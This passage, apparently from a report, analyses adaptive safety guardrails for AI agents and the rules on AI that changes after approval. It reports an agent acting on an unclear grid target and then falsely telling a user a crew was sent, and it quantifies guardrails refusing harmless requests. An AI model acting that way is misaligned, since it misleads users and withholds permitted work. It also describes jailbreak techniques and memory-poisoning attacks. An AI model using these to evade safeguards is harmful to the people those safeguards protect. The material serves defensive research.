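The software also adds together the counts of similar rules when it merges them, so it can count one report several times. A rule about sharing public information finished with 170 confirmations, which is surprisingly many given that each privacy benchmark supplied only 500 cases over the whole simulation and only mistakes produced reports.

LiSA does not apply the confidence test to narrow rules. These rules exist only where reports conflict, so a test that penalises contradictions would remove many of them. The guardrail receives their counts and determines how much weight to give them.

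### Three other kinds of memory

Kim and colleagues compared LiSA with three earlier memory systems. They had to adapt two of the systems because these were designed for long tasks rather than single decisions.

The first, *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), keeps a list of safety checks for each type of action. It uses two copies of the same language model. When an agent is about to act, one copy finds the checks stored for similar actions and revises, merges or adds to them. The other carries out the checks, sometimes with a software tool, and deletes any that are redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate work. For example, if an agent is about to move a file, AGrail can check whether the move would overwrite a file of the same name.

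In its developers' tests, AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped every prompt injection against an agent working in an operating system and blocked 4.4% of harmless actions. Attacks hidden in the code of web pages still succeeded about 17% of the time. AGrail could inspect the agent's surroundings in some of these tests, but the LiSA comparison used written descriptions of cases, which gave it little to inspect.

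Synapse stores each corrected case and retrieves similar ones, while ReasoningBank turns past cases into general written lessons. The original system in *ReasoningBank* (2025) learns from both successes and failures, but the adapted version tested here received only failures, like the other methods. It shows how broad rules perform without LiSA's narrow rules or confidence test.

### Simulated days on three benchmarks

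The simulations used two privacy benchmarks, ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, with extra ambiguous cases, and a third benchmark, AgentHarm. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) introduced ConfAIde to test whether models understand what people expect to stay private. *1-2-3 Check* (2025) describes one kind of case, in which three people discuss a secret about someone who later joins them. PrivacyLens gives agents vague instructions to carry out without breaking unwritten norms. *AgentHarm* (2024) consists of harmful requests that take several steps with tools. The LiSA simulations reduced every case to a single choice between allowing and refusing.

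On each simulated day, the guardrail decided 50 privacy cases or 60 AgentHarm cases. It then received the correct label for every case it had got wrong, updated its memory, and was tested on cases it never learned from. The privacy simulations lasted ten days, with 500 test cases each, and AgentHarm lasted five days, with 116 test cases. Cases derived from the same scenario were used either for learning or for testing, so the guardrail could not learn from near-copies of test cases.

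The table gives final F1 scores with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail, averaged over the three benchmarks and five repetitions. They are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for refusals and the F1 for permissions:

| Method | All reports correct | 10% of reports wrong | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail's checklist | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
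| Stored cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules alone (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

If the two labels were equally common and mistakes were split evenly between them, the unadapted guardrail would make about 18 mistakes in 100 decisions and LiSA about 4. LiSA also did best with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the guardrail, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. The scores don't show how many of the remaining mistakes were leaks and how many were false refusals.

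Broad rules account for most of LiSA's improvement over no adaptation, and narrow rules account for much of the rest. Removing the narrow rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931. Removing the confidence test instead lowered it only to 0.959, but roughly doubled the variation between repetitions. Removing both lowered it to 0.925.

The score also depends on which model writes the rules. It was 0.941 when Gemini 3 Flash wrote them instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.915 when the small Flash-Lite model wrote its own rules. A poor rule does more damage than a single poor decision because the guardrail may apply it to many later cases.

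LiSA writes rules outside the guardrail's live work, using about 427 input tokens and 2,300 output tokens per report, or about 27 tokens per decision when spread over 100 later decisions. Looking up and considering the rules adds time to each decision, but Kim and colleagues found that adding LiSA to the small model gave a better balance of speed and accuracy than switching to a larger model without a memory.

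The simulations don't test the argument for avoiding retraining, because neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a retrained guardrail. Each benchmark also has a single set of correct answers, so no experiment gave two organisations different rules for the same case. Separate memories should help most when rules differ in this way.

### What wrong reports do to a memory

A broad rule can spread the effect of a user report across a whole subject, whether the report is right or wrong, while a stored case affects only similar cases. Broad rules alone scored well above stored cases when all reports were correct, but slightly below them when 20% were wrong.

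The confidence test prevented most of this damage. At the same 20% error rate, LiSA scored 0.854 without the test, about the same as broad rules alone. Requiring high past accuracy raised the score to 0.883, and accounting for the amount of evidence raised it to 0.917.

However, the simulated errors were unusual because every wrong report agreed with the guardrail's original decision. The guardrail received reports only about cases it had got wrong, and the researchers made a report wrong by reversing its label. With only two labels, this always restored the guardrail's mistaken decision. No simulated user complained about a correct decision, as someone might after a guardrail rightly refused to share a colleague's medical details. Software could also have discarded every wrong report by checking whether the "correction" matched the original decision.

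Random errors are easier to withstand than deliberate ones because they partly cancel out. If 20 users report the same kind of mistake and 4 of the reports are wrong, the resulting rule would start with 16 confirmations and 4 contradictions and pass. But a rule based on five false reports that agree with each other would also pass if they were the only reports that day. LiSA's rules can take effect without human approval, whereas at Sangfor a person confirms each failure before retraining. Attacks on a memory that changes while agents are working require stronger defences than counting reports.

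Errors can also persist because what an agent remembers affects what it later learns. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that when agents copied a faulty past record and stored the result, the error could spread to later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which a faulty rule shapes an agent's later experience and the agent then saves the rule again. LiSA is less prone to this because it learns from users' corrections rather than from its own unreviewed decisions. But a bad rule will stay in use if nobody reports the mistakes it causes.

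### A second test, with a simple learner retrained each round

In October 2026, a team that included four of LiSA's developers tested LiSA on different benchmarks. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and introduces a rival guardrail. The new guardrail writes its rules, such as a ban on sending confidential data outside the organisation, as executable conditions that software can check for contradictions before they take effect. The researchers had an interest in the new guardrail doing well, and many of the scores cover only cases that its rules could decide.

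LiSA still helped, but less than in its original tests. After 30 rounds of updates, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.71 for a guardrail without memory, 0.80 for AGrail and 0.85 for VEPA. Its large lead over AGrail had almost disappeared. The benchmarks used recorded agent actions and covered security problems such as data theft as well as safety, so LiSA's earlier advantage may have depended partly on the privacy cases.

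The wrong reports in this test were also more realistic. The methods received labels for half of all cases, including those they had decided correctly, so a reversed label could now contradict a correct decision. In a shorter, ten-round simulation, reversing 10% of the labels lowered LiSA's score from 0.80 to 0.76, just below AGrail's 0.77. When the false labels were all about prompt injections, LiSA scored 0.78. That score is an average over every kind of case, so it could hide a larger decline on prompt injections.

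After its updates, LiSA also wrongly decided 8.5% of the cases that every method had initially decided correctly, compared with 3.8% for VEPA. Kim and colleagues had not reported such a figure. LiSA does not test new rules against earlier correct decisions before using them.

Nguyen and colleagues also included a method that the original comparison lacked, one that retrains on everything in each round. RIPPER is an algorithm from 1995 that learns short if-then rules from labelled examples. A language model first converted each case into a list of fixed categories, such as the type of action and the sensitivity of the data. RIPPER then learned a new set of rules from all the labels received so far:

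| Share of cases with feedback | RIPPER, retrained each round | LiSA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The two were practically equal, even when feedback was scarce. RIPPER got 12.7% of the previously correct decisions wrong, so LiSA was less disruptive. RIPPER is far simpler than a neural guardrail, so its success is weak evidence of how well Sangfor's method would work with so few reports. But it does show that sparse feedback alone doesn't make retraining impractical.

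### How long a mistake lasts

LiSA refreshed its memory once a day in the simulations. If mistakes occur evenly through the day, the average delay before the next refresh is 12 hours, and the longest is nearly 24. Sangfor takes about as long to retrain its guardrail once someone starts to confirm a failure. LiSA could refresh every hour instead, because the rule-writing model only has to process new reports.

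Waiting for enough reports could take much longer. The simulations assumed that users report every mistake, but if users report only 2% of cases and a guardrail makes the same mistake 20 times a day, collecting five confirmations for a rule from those reports alone would take more than 12 days. The guardrail would make the mistake 250 times in that period. Hourly refreshes would barely shorten the wait. Sangfor's method would need even longer to gather 30 examples from customers alone, but its security team also has other sources.

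Some mistakes are also much less likely than others to produce a report. A user notices immediately when the guardrail refuses a request and has a reason to complain, but a person whose secret an agent reveals may never find out. Over time, a memory built from such reports would tend to gain rules that allow more requests, and few that prevent leaks. The simulations couldn't reveal this tendency because both kinds of mistake were equally likely to be reported in them.

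An operator could compensate by requiring more evidence for rules that allow an action than for rules that refuse one. LiSA has a separate threshold for each, but Kim and colleagues set both to 0.55 and did not establish how well different settings would control the balance between leaks and false refusals. A higher threshold would also do nothing about leaks that nobody reports, so the operator would still need to check a sample of allowed actions for them.

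## Membrane and SafeCoEvo, defences that learn while agents are working

LiSA refreshed its memory once a day in its simulations. Two other systems from 2026 can learn from a case as soon as it ends, so a lesson from one request can affect the next. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the South Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, describes a guardrail that changes only its memory. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines fast memory updates with slower retraining of the guardrail's weights.

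### Storing both sides of a case

Membrane is a guardrail that decides whether to pass a request on to a chatbot or an agent. It stores what it learns in cells. Each cell describes one kind of attack by its strategy, what the request asks for and the intended harm. The cell also lists the conditions that justify blocking a request and the similar-looking requests that Membrane must allow. Choi and colleagues call this a contrastive safety memory.

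In one example from Membrane, an attacker posed as a wildlife crime researcher and asked where traffickers sell ivory undetected, and the guardrail let the request through. The harmless counterpart was a question about where tourists can legally photograph elephants. From this pair, Membrane created a cell that blocks requests for operational details under a research pretext and allows questions about legal wildlife watching. It files the cell under persuasion, not ivory, so the cell can also apply to persuasive requests on other topics. When the researchers filled the memory with one kind of attack and tested it on another, Membrane kept 87% to 88% of its score.

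After each case, a language model chooses whether to create a cell, update one, delete one or leave the memory alone. A second prompt generates the cell's text, and ordinary software rejects cells that are malformed or nearly identical to an existing one. When a new request arrives, Membrane retrieves similar cells, discards those that don't apply and then decides how to handle the request. This takes 13 to 15 seconds per request on the researchers' hardware. Skipping the step that discards irrelevant cells reduces the time to about 2.4 seconds but lowers accuracy by a few points.

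### Deciding first, learning afterwards

A test after training measures how well a guardrail performs once it has learned, but not how many mistakes it made while learning. In a test-then-learn evaluation, the guardrail must decide on each request before learning from it. Suppose a guardrail meets a new attack 176 times, misses the first 50 and catches the rest. It would get a perfect score on a test after training, but a test-then-learn evaluation of the whole stream would count the 50 misses, or 28%, and show when they stopped. The number of misses is the update lag, measured in cases instead of hours.

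Choi and colleagues ran this kind of evaluation with six published attack methods on two benchmarks, AgentHarm and HarmBench (a collection of harmful requests to chatbots), making 12 streams. For each stream, they withheld one attack method and gave the memory a few examples of the other five. They then sent the guardrail attacks that used the withheld method, 320 on HarmBench or 176 on AgentHarm, mixed with an equal number of harmless requests. The underlying requests never repeated, so the guardrail could not score well by memorising answers. For comparison, they ran the same memory with learning switched off.

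For the live memory, the published scores cover only the last stretch of each stream, so they measure how well it performed by the end but not how many attacks got through earlier, which this protocol could also measure. The AgentHarm streams involved no real actions, because the researchers judged only whether a model described the harmful task.

### More attacks stopped, more users refused

The live memory beat the frozen one on 11 of the 12 streams and was practically level on the other. The largest gains came on AgentHarm:

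| Withheld attack | Attacks missed, frozen → live | Harmless requests refused, frozen → live | F1, frozen → live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 73.9% → 34.5% | 5.1% → 17.0% | 41.0 → 73.2 |
| Repeated refinement | 42.0% → 23.2% | 4.0% → 10.7% | 72.3 → 82.6 |
| Branching search | 27.8% → 14.3% | 9.1% → 15.1% | 80.5 → 85.3 |
| Request nested in a technical task | 31.2% → 1.8% | 7.4% → 13.0% | 78.9 → 92.3 |
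| Scrambled text | 33.0% → 6.5% | 8.0% → 17.6% | 77.6 → 87.6 |
| Growing library of strategies | 53.4% → 39.9% | 4.5% → 9.4% | 62.6 → 72.3 |

F1 here combines the share of attacks blocked with the share of harmless requests allowed, so a guardrail that blocks everything scores 0, which it would not under the usual F1. The persuasion stream gained 32.2 points, the most of any stream, partly because the frozen memory did so poorly on it.

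False refusals rose on 11 of the 12 streams. The increases were small on HarmBench, where the live memory never refused more than 5.4% of harmless requests, but larger on AgentHarm. Choi and colleagues argue that the memory started out too permissive because it had seen few examples, and that learning moved it towards the balance of a fully prepared memory. This explains only some of the rise, because three of the six AgentHarm streams ended above 14%, the highest rate for a fully prepared memory in the main tests. The rate also depends on the model. With four other open models, a fully prepared memory refused between 11% and 48% of harmless AgentHarm tasks.

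Half of the requests in each stream were attacks, so the results understate how many harmless requests could be refused for each attack stopped when attacks are rarer. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, live learning against the persuasion attack would stop about 39 more attacks in 100,000 requests. At the rates in the table, it would also refuse about 11,900 more harmless requests, or about 300 for every extra attack stopped. The real ratio would probably be lower, because AgentHarm's harmless tasks are counterparts of harmful ones and most everyday requests are easier to judge. Even 30 refusals per extra attack stopped would be hard to accept if the failure being prevented were mild.

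### How attacks teach a guardrail to refuse

AdaptiveGuard risked overblocking because it updated itself only on attacks, and a guardrail with a memory can develop the same problem. As attacks accumulate, the memory fills with reasons to refuse, and the guardrail may retrieve them for a harmless request with similar wording. Choi and colleagues measured this by adding Membrane's parts one at a time. Without a memory, the guardrail missed 52.8% of harmful HarmBench requests and refused 4.3% of harmless ones. Memory cells that described only what to refuse cut the misses to 15.5% but raised false refusals to 13.7%. Adding descriptions of what to allow barely helped until the guardrail also learned from a harmless counterpart of each attack. False refusals then fell to 3.7%, and the guardrail caught slightly more attacks. On AgentHarm, false refusals rose from 14.3% without a memory to 27.3%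 with the refusal-only cells, then fell to 13.2% with the harmless counterparts.

In the live streams, the researchers supplied a harmless counterpart for every attack, but real attacks come without one. Choi and colleagues leave it to future work to have Membrane write the counterpart itself while in service. Until someone shows that this works, an operator should expect a false-refusal rate between the paired and one-sided results.

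Learning in the weights can cause the same problem more severely. The researchers fine-tuned the same guardrail on the examples of the other five attacks, then tested it on the withheld one. These are averages or ranges over the six HarmBench streams:

| Guardrail | Attacks missed | Harmless requests refused | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen memory | 23.5% | 2.5% to 5.0% | 84.8 |
| Live memory | 12.7% | 3.6% to 5.4% | 90.9 |
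| Fine-tuned weights | 0.9% | 17.5% to 20.4% | 88.9 |

The fine-tuned guardrail caught nearly every attack, but largely because it refused more prompts of every kind. It refused 52.5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while the same model refused 16.0% before any adaptation and 9.1% with a frozen Membrane memory.

The comparison was uneven, however, because the live memory learned from the withheld attack during the stream, while the fine-tuned guardrail never saw it. With the same experience, fine-tuning scored four points higher than the frozen memory but refused many more harmless requests. The live memory's lead is therefore better evidence for continuing to learn than for storing lessons in a memory. Retraining does not have to make a guardrail this strict, since Sangfor's balanced training data reduced false refusals.

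### One loop after every task, another after 512

SafeCoEvo, which a team from East China Normal University and several partners published in September 2026, protects an agent with a harness and a guardrail. The harness is the instructions and stored lessons that shape what the agent does. The guardrail is a 4-billion-parameter model that judges risky steps during a task. The much larger model that performs the tasks never changes.

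The fast loop updates the harness after every task. A language model reads the record of what the agent did and feedback on whether the outcome was safe and whether the agent finished the job. It can then edit the general instructions, the remembered lessons, the step-by-step procedures, the lessons about permissions, and the rules for interpreting the guardrail's verdicts. Edits apply from the next task. One task is enough to add a remembered lesson, but a new procedure requires the same failure in at least three tasks.

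In one example, a user asked the agent to deal with power cuts in the north of a city. The agent admitted it didn't know which grid served the north, chose one anyway, sent a maintenance team and restored power. A status check then showed no team on the way, but the agent told the user it had sent one. The fast loop stored two lessons: an agent should not change critical infrastructure while the target is unclear, and it should report what a check shows even if that means admitting the task is incomplete.

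The slow loop learns from single verdicts instead of whole tasks. It records each of the guardrail's verdicts with the situation, the proposed action and feedback on whether the action was in fact unsafe. After 512 tasks, reinforcement learning retrains the guardrail on these records. Training penalises the guardrail more for missing an unsafe action than for blocking a safe one. A further penalty keeps the new version close to the original, which limits how much it can forget.

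The arrangement resembles the invented company's quick rule followed by a retrained guardrail, except that the written lessons stay in use alongside the guardrail. Cheng and colleagues expect these lessons to become repetitive and contradictory as they accumulate, and hope that training can absorb the most durable ones.

### What each loop contributed

The system worked through 1,024 tasks in a fixed order. An attacker had planted a malicious tool in 620 of them, and the other 404 tested safety more generally.

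| Version | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loop | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Fast loop only | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| Both loops | 14.0% | 76.1% |

These figures cover the whole stream, including mistakes made before the system had learned anything, so they reflect the update lag better than Membrane's do. The retrained guardrail was available only for the second half of the stream, where it reduced unsafe outcomes from about 17% to 9%.

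The agent also completed far more tasks with the fast loop, so extra strictness can't explain the results. Where an attacker had planted a tool, completion rose from 28% to 79%. This may be partly because the feedback covers completion as well as safety. An agent that abandons a legitimate job when attacked fails on completion, so the harness can learn to ignore the attack and finish the job.

Cheng and colleagues tested the system without the slow loop and without either loop, but never with the slow loop alone, so their experiments can't show whether retraining would have achieved much without the written lessons. A test of the guardrail by itself suggests a modest effect. On ATBench, a set of 1,000 cases from another source, retraining raised the number of correct verdicts from 802 to 810. The guardrail caught 75.5% of unsafe cases, up from 72.8%, and wrongly flagged 11.7% of safe ones,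 up from 10.4%.

The researchers then switched learning off and tried 300 new tasks. With neither loop, 19% ended unsafely. The fast loop reduced this to 7.7%, and one round of retraining made no further difference. A version retrained on all 1,024 tasks reached 5.7%, which is six fewer unsafe outcomes in 300.

Nearly all of this improvement came from the 200 tasks with planted attacks, where unsafe outcomes fell from 20% to none. On the 100 general safety tasks, unsafe outcomes rose from 17 to 23 after the fast loop had learned its lessons, and returned to 17 only with the second retraining. This rise could be due to chance, but the lessons that worked against one recurring type of attack gave no visible protection against more varied failures.

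### Turning lessons into programs

Written lessons depend on a model interpreting them correctly each time. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, store lessons as short programs instead. Their system, EVOLVE, comes from a team led from Beihang University in Beijing, separate from the one behind AdaptiveGuard. It works as follows:

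1. A language model examines the user's request and the actions the agent plans, names any risk and decides whether a check is needed.
2. If so, it writes a program that reads the request and the planned actions and reports whether they are risky.
3. It searches a library for a similar program and, if it finds one, merges the two.
4. The new program runs in a sandbox, and a separate prompt audits its code.
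5. If the program fails the audit, the model repairs it up to three times and then discards it. Programs that pass enter the library.
6. The model weighs the program's result with the other evidence and decides whether the action is safe.

EVOLVE writes the check before it gives its verdict, so if it detects the risk, it can stop the first case of a failure with no update lag.

The audit exists because models write insecure code even when the code is meant for security. On average, more than 20% of new programs contained a weakness, although the instructions had listed the weaknesses to avoid. One program that checked emails containing genetic data could have exposed sensitive information in a log file. Auditing and repair reduced the share of flawed programs from 44.8% to 8.2% for coding tasks with DeepSeek as the underlying model, and from 15.9% to 1.9% for financial tasks with GPT-4o.

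Those figures come from a language model's judgement, but four security researchers confirmed the trend. They inspected samples from before and after the audit without seeing the model's verdicts, and found flaws in 86 of 360 programs (24%) before the audit and 26 of 360 (7%) after it.

The benefit to the agent's safety is less certain. Yang and colleagues publish no results for EVOLVE without its audit, so their experiments show that the audit produces cleaner code, but not that it leads to better decisions. They did measure the effect of the library of stored programs. On 252 recorded cases, GPT-4o caught about 98% of the unsafe ones with or without the library. Its reported scores imply that it wrongly flagged 91 of the 97 safe cases without the library and 53 with it, which is a large improvement but still far too many false alarms for everyday use. EVOLVE had also built the library while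 working through the same 252 cases, so the library might help less with new ones. Test-then-learn evaluation avoids this problem.

### Feedback outside the laboratory

SafeCoEvo has the most demanding requirements. Its feedback comes from the benchmarks' official evaluators, which are set up to check what each task was testing, and the fast loop is designed to treat that feedback as correct. A company would often know whether an agent had finished a job, but it might not learn for weeks that the agent had leaked a file. Retraining also needs reliable labels to decide when to stop. On a separate set of 200 tasks, unsafe outcomes fell from 18.5% to 6.6% by the thirteenth pass through the training data, then rose again even though the training measure still looked good. A busy company might collect 512 tasks within minutes but could easily take longer to find out which ones went wrong. Cheng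 and colleagues did not test the system with missing or mistaken feedback.

A company could more easily reproduce Membrane's feedback on its own traffic. The feedback came from a second language model, from a different family than the guardrail, which reviewed each case without access to the correct labels. On HarmBench, using the correct labels changed Membrane's final F1 by no more than 1.6 points for any attack. But all six attack methods were already public, and a reviewer may be much less reliable on a new one. If it mistakes a successful attack for a harmless request, Membrane either learns nothing from the case or learns to allow the next such attack.

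EVOLVE doesn't need labels, because the underlying model judges what is risky itself. Its judgements matched those of human experts in 80% to 83% of sampled cases. Working without labels makes EVOLVE the easiest of the three to deploy but also the hardest to correct. When the model's analysis is wrong, the mistake can become a stored program, and the system gets no later user reports that would reveal it.

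### Keeping a bad lesson from spreading

Membrane tested deliberate sabotage. In the milder version, an attacker controlled the feedback but had to go through the normal learning process. Poisoning a fifth of the lessons this way raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4% and barely increased the success rate of attacks. An attacker who could write cells directly into the memory raised false refusals to 32.1%. In both versions, making the guardrail refuse legitimate requests was easier than making it accept harmful ones.

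LiSA withholds a rule until enough reports support it. Membrane can instead give less weight to cells from unverified sources. With the weight cut to a tenth, the guardrail never retrieved the planted cells, and its false refusals returned to normal. The same setting would also keep it from using a genuine lesson until someone had verified it. An operator who applied the setting to every new cell would be safe from sabotage, but would have to wait for human review, which live learning is meant to avoid.

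SafeCoEvo has less protection. It instructs the model that edits the harness to use only verified feedback and never to teach an agent to evade a safety control. The only automatic check before an edit takes effect is of its format, so a mistaken lesson can influence every later task until the model revises it. The slow loop has more protection because the researchers compare retrained versions on the separate set of 200 tasks before choosing one.

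EVOLVE's audit checks a new program for logical errors and ten kinds of security weakness, but does not test it on a range of ordinary requests, so it catches faulty code but not misguided rules. A program that blocked every transfer to a new payee could pass. The model that makes the final decision can overrule a program, which offers some protection, but the same underlying model also wrote and audited that program.

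None of the three systems retests earlier harmless requests before using a new lesson, as a cautious developer would before releasing a retrained model. At 13 seconds per request, rechecking 300 stored requests one after another would delay Membrane's new lesson by 65 minutes, and running them in parallel would be much faster. The operator would then know, before the lesson took effect, which of those harmless requests the system would start refusing.

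## Rules for AI that changes after approval

Membrane, SafeCoEvo and EVOLVE could change their own defences during a test because nobody outside the research teams had to approve each change. A company that sells AI for diagnosing patients has less freedom. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk medical devices before they go on sale. If a manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again. The law can therefore add a stage to the update lag, between a company testing a repair and patients benefiting from it.

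### Why the FDA approved locked algorithms

A locked algorithm stays the same until its manufacturer releases a new version. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, reports that devices on the market are generally locked. The FDA reviews a device on the assumption that patients will get the product it examined. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that a device that keeps learning can diverge from that product. The original test results then become weaker evidence of its safety.

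The number of versions is also a problem. If 200 hospitals each had a copy that adapted to local patients once a week, there would be 10,400 versions within a year, too many to run a clinical study of each. A regulator would instead have to certify the learning method and trust it to produce safe versions from data nobody has seen yet.

A locked device can become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual decline, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. Even when a manufacturer notices the decline and retrains the device, the FDA has generally required a follow-on submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Patients remain exposed to the known weakness while the FDA reviews the retrained device.

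### Approving a change before anyone makes it

In 2019 the FDA proposed a way round this, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends three parts:

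1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also covers how often updates will happen, whether software or a person will make them, and whether every device will get the same one.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It fixes the pass mark in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

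The plan's details matter because a manufacturer that departs from them may be selling an illegal device. According to the December 2024 edition of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a deviation would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could seize it or go to court.

A plan may include automatic updates, and the FDA considers devices that keep learning case by case. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far an automatic update can go, and it recommends keeping the list of changes short and specific. This works for improvements a manufacturer already has in mind, but a plan can't describe the fix for a failure that nobody foresaw.

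### A patient monitor, inside and outside its plan

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The software's plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, provided that the model still detects nearly as many real emergencies.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original device catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows that rate to fall by at most 3 percentage points. After retraining, false alarms fall by a third and the device catches 89.5% of emergencies. According to the statistical test, the change in detection is between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 1. The whole range is within the limit, so the manufacturer can update the label, tell users and release the new version without a new submission to the FDA.

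If the manufacturer had tested fewer patients, the range might have run from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3. The update would then fail with the same 89.5%, because the data could not rule out an unacceptable loss. The manufacturer would need more test data or a better model, even though the update might be safe.

In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs a new submission because predicting a future emergency is a different task from detecting a present one, and the plan contained no method for testing it. The improvement could be real and valuable, but the FDA has not examined the evidence for it.

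A change can also fall outside a plan because of how the manufacturer tests it. In another example, a company follows its plan when retraining software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard. The FDA would require a new submission for that change too.

The monitor's plan compares each new version with the original device. This prevents the gradual losses that Sangfor's release rule allows, but a later version can still lose improvements made since the original.

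### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, a device updated under such a plan, checks chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the first if any of these is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

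The new version found 37 of the 83, three more than the old one, and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217 patients, three fewer. These small gains could be due to chance, but the plan required only evidence that the new version was not worse by 10 points or more, and it passed easily.

A ten-point margin is generous for a device that originally found 41% of cases, since a drop that large would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find. With the same statistical precision, a version that found four fewer patients than the original could still have passed this part of the test. The update also did not fix the device's main weakness. Among patients whose lung capacity was still fairly normal, both versions found only 11.8% of cases.

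Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA. They argue that comparing versions on stored cases is much faster than running a new clinical study, and that improvements could take years to reach patients under the older rules. Both claims are plausible, but the paper doesn't report how long this update took. Testing every version on the same 300 patients also becomes less informative over time, because developers may start choosing changes that happen to suit those patients.

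### Few manufacturers use the plans

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) authorised in 2024. The two studies probably counted different sets of devices, since the first averages about 265 a year and the second includes only 168 for 2024. By either count, most new AI devices have no plan, so a significant change to one still needs its own submission.

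The study that reported the lower figure found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, so the process does not seem limited to experts. It could not determine why others had not obtained them. One possible reason is that a plan requires a company to predict its updates before it has seen how the device performs in hospitals. The final guidance was also only a year old when the study period ended.

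### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, explain that the Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess them. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system must be checked again for compliance with the Act, through a new conformity assessment, after any "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes, so the exception should cover retraining by engineers as well as automatic learning.

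The EU AI Act is less specific than the FDA about what a plan should contain, which leaves more to the assessor's judgment. It also supplements the EU's medical device rules, so a change that needs no new assessment under the Act may still need approval under those rules.

Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the inputs it later learns from, or to reduce the risk as far as possible. Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient is developing sepsis, and doctors treat the patient in time. The records then show no sepsis, so the software may learn that its warning was false and fail to flag the next similar patient. The manufacturer could record which patients were treated after a warning and exclude them from the training data, or have doctors label those cases. The Act requires suitable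 measures but does not specify any.

As of December 2026, neither article applies to medical devices in practice. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley, and postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for instance in employment, education or migration | December 2, 2027 |
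| AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The transition rules may discourage some repairs. Under Article 111(2), most high-risk systems already on the market before these dates stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly. A company could put off a major redesign, even a beneficial one, because it would bring the whole system under the Act.

Neither the FDA's plans nor the EU exception fully covers devices built on someone else's general-purpose model. Khan and Saeed point out that the model's developer may retrain it, changing how the medical product behaves even if the hospital using it does nothing. A device manufacturer can plan its own updates, but it needs a contract or a fixed version of the model to control its supplier's updates.

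### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Lawmakers have set firmer time limits for reporting failures than for repairing them:

| Rule | Deadline for a report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Applies from January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Depends on the postponed high-risk rules |
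| EU code of practice (the most capable general-purpose models) | 15 days for serious harm, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Voluntary, in use |

The California and New York laws cover developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. In the EU, medical devices mostly fall under the separate reporting rules in device law.

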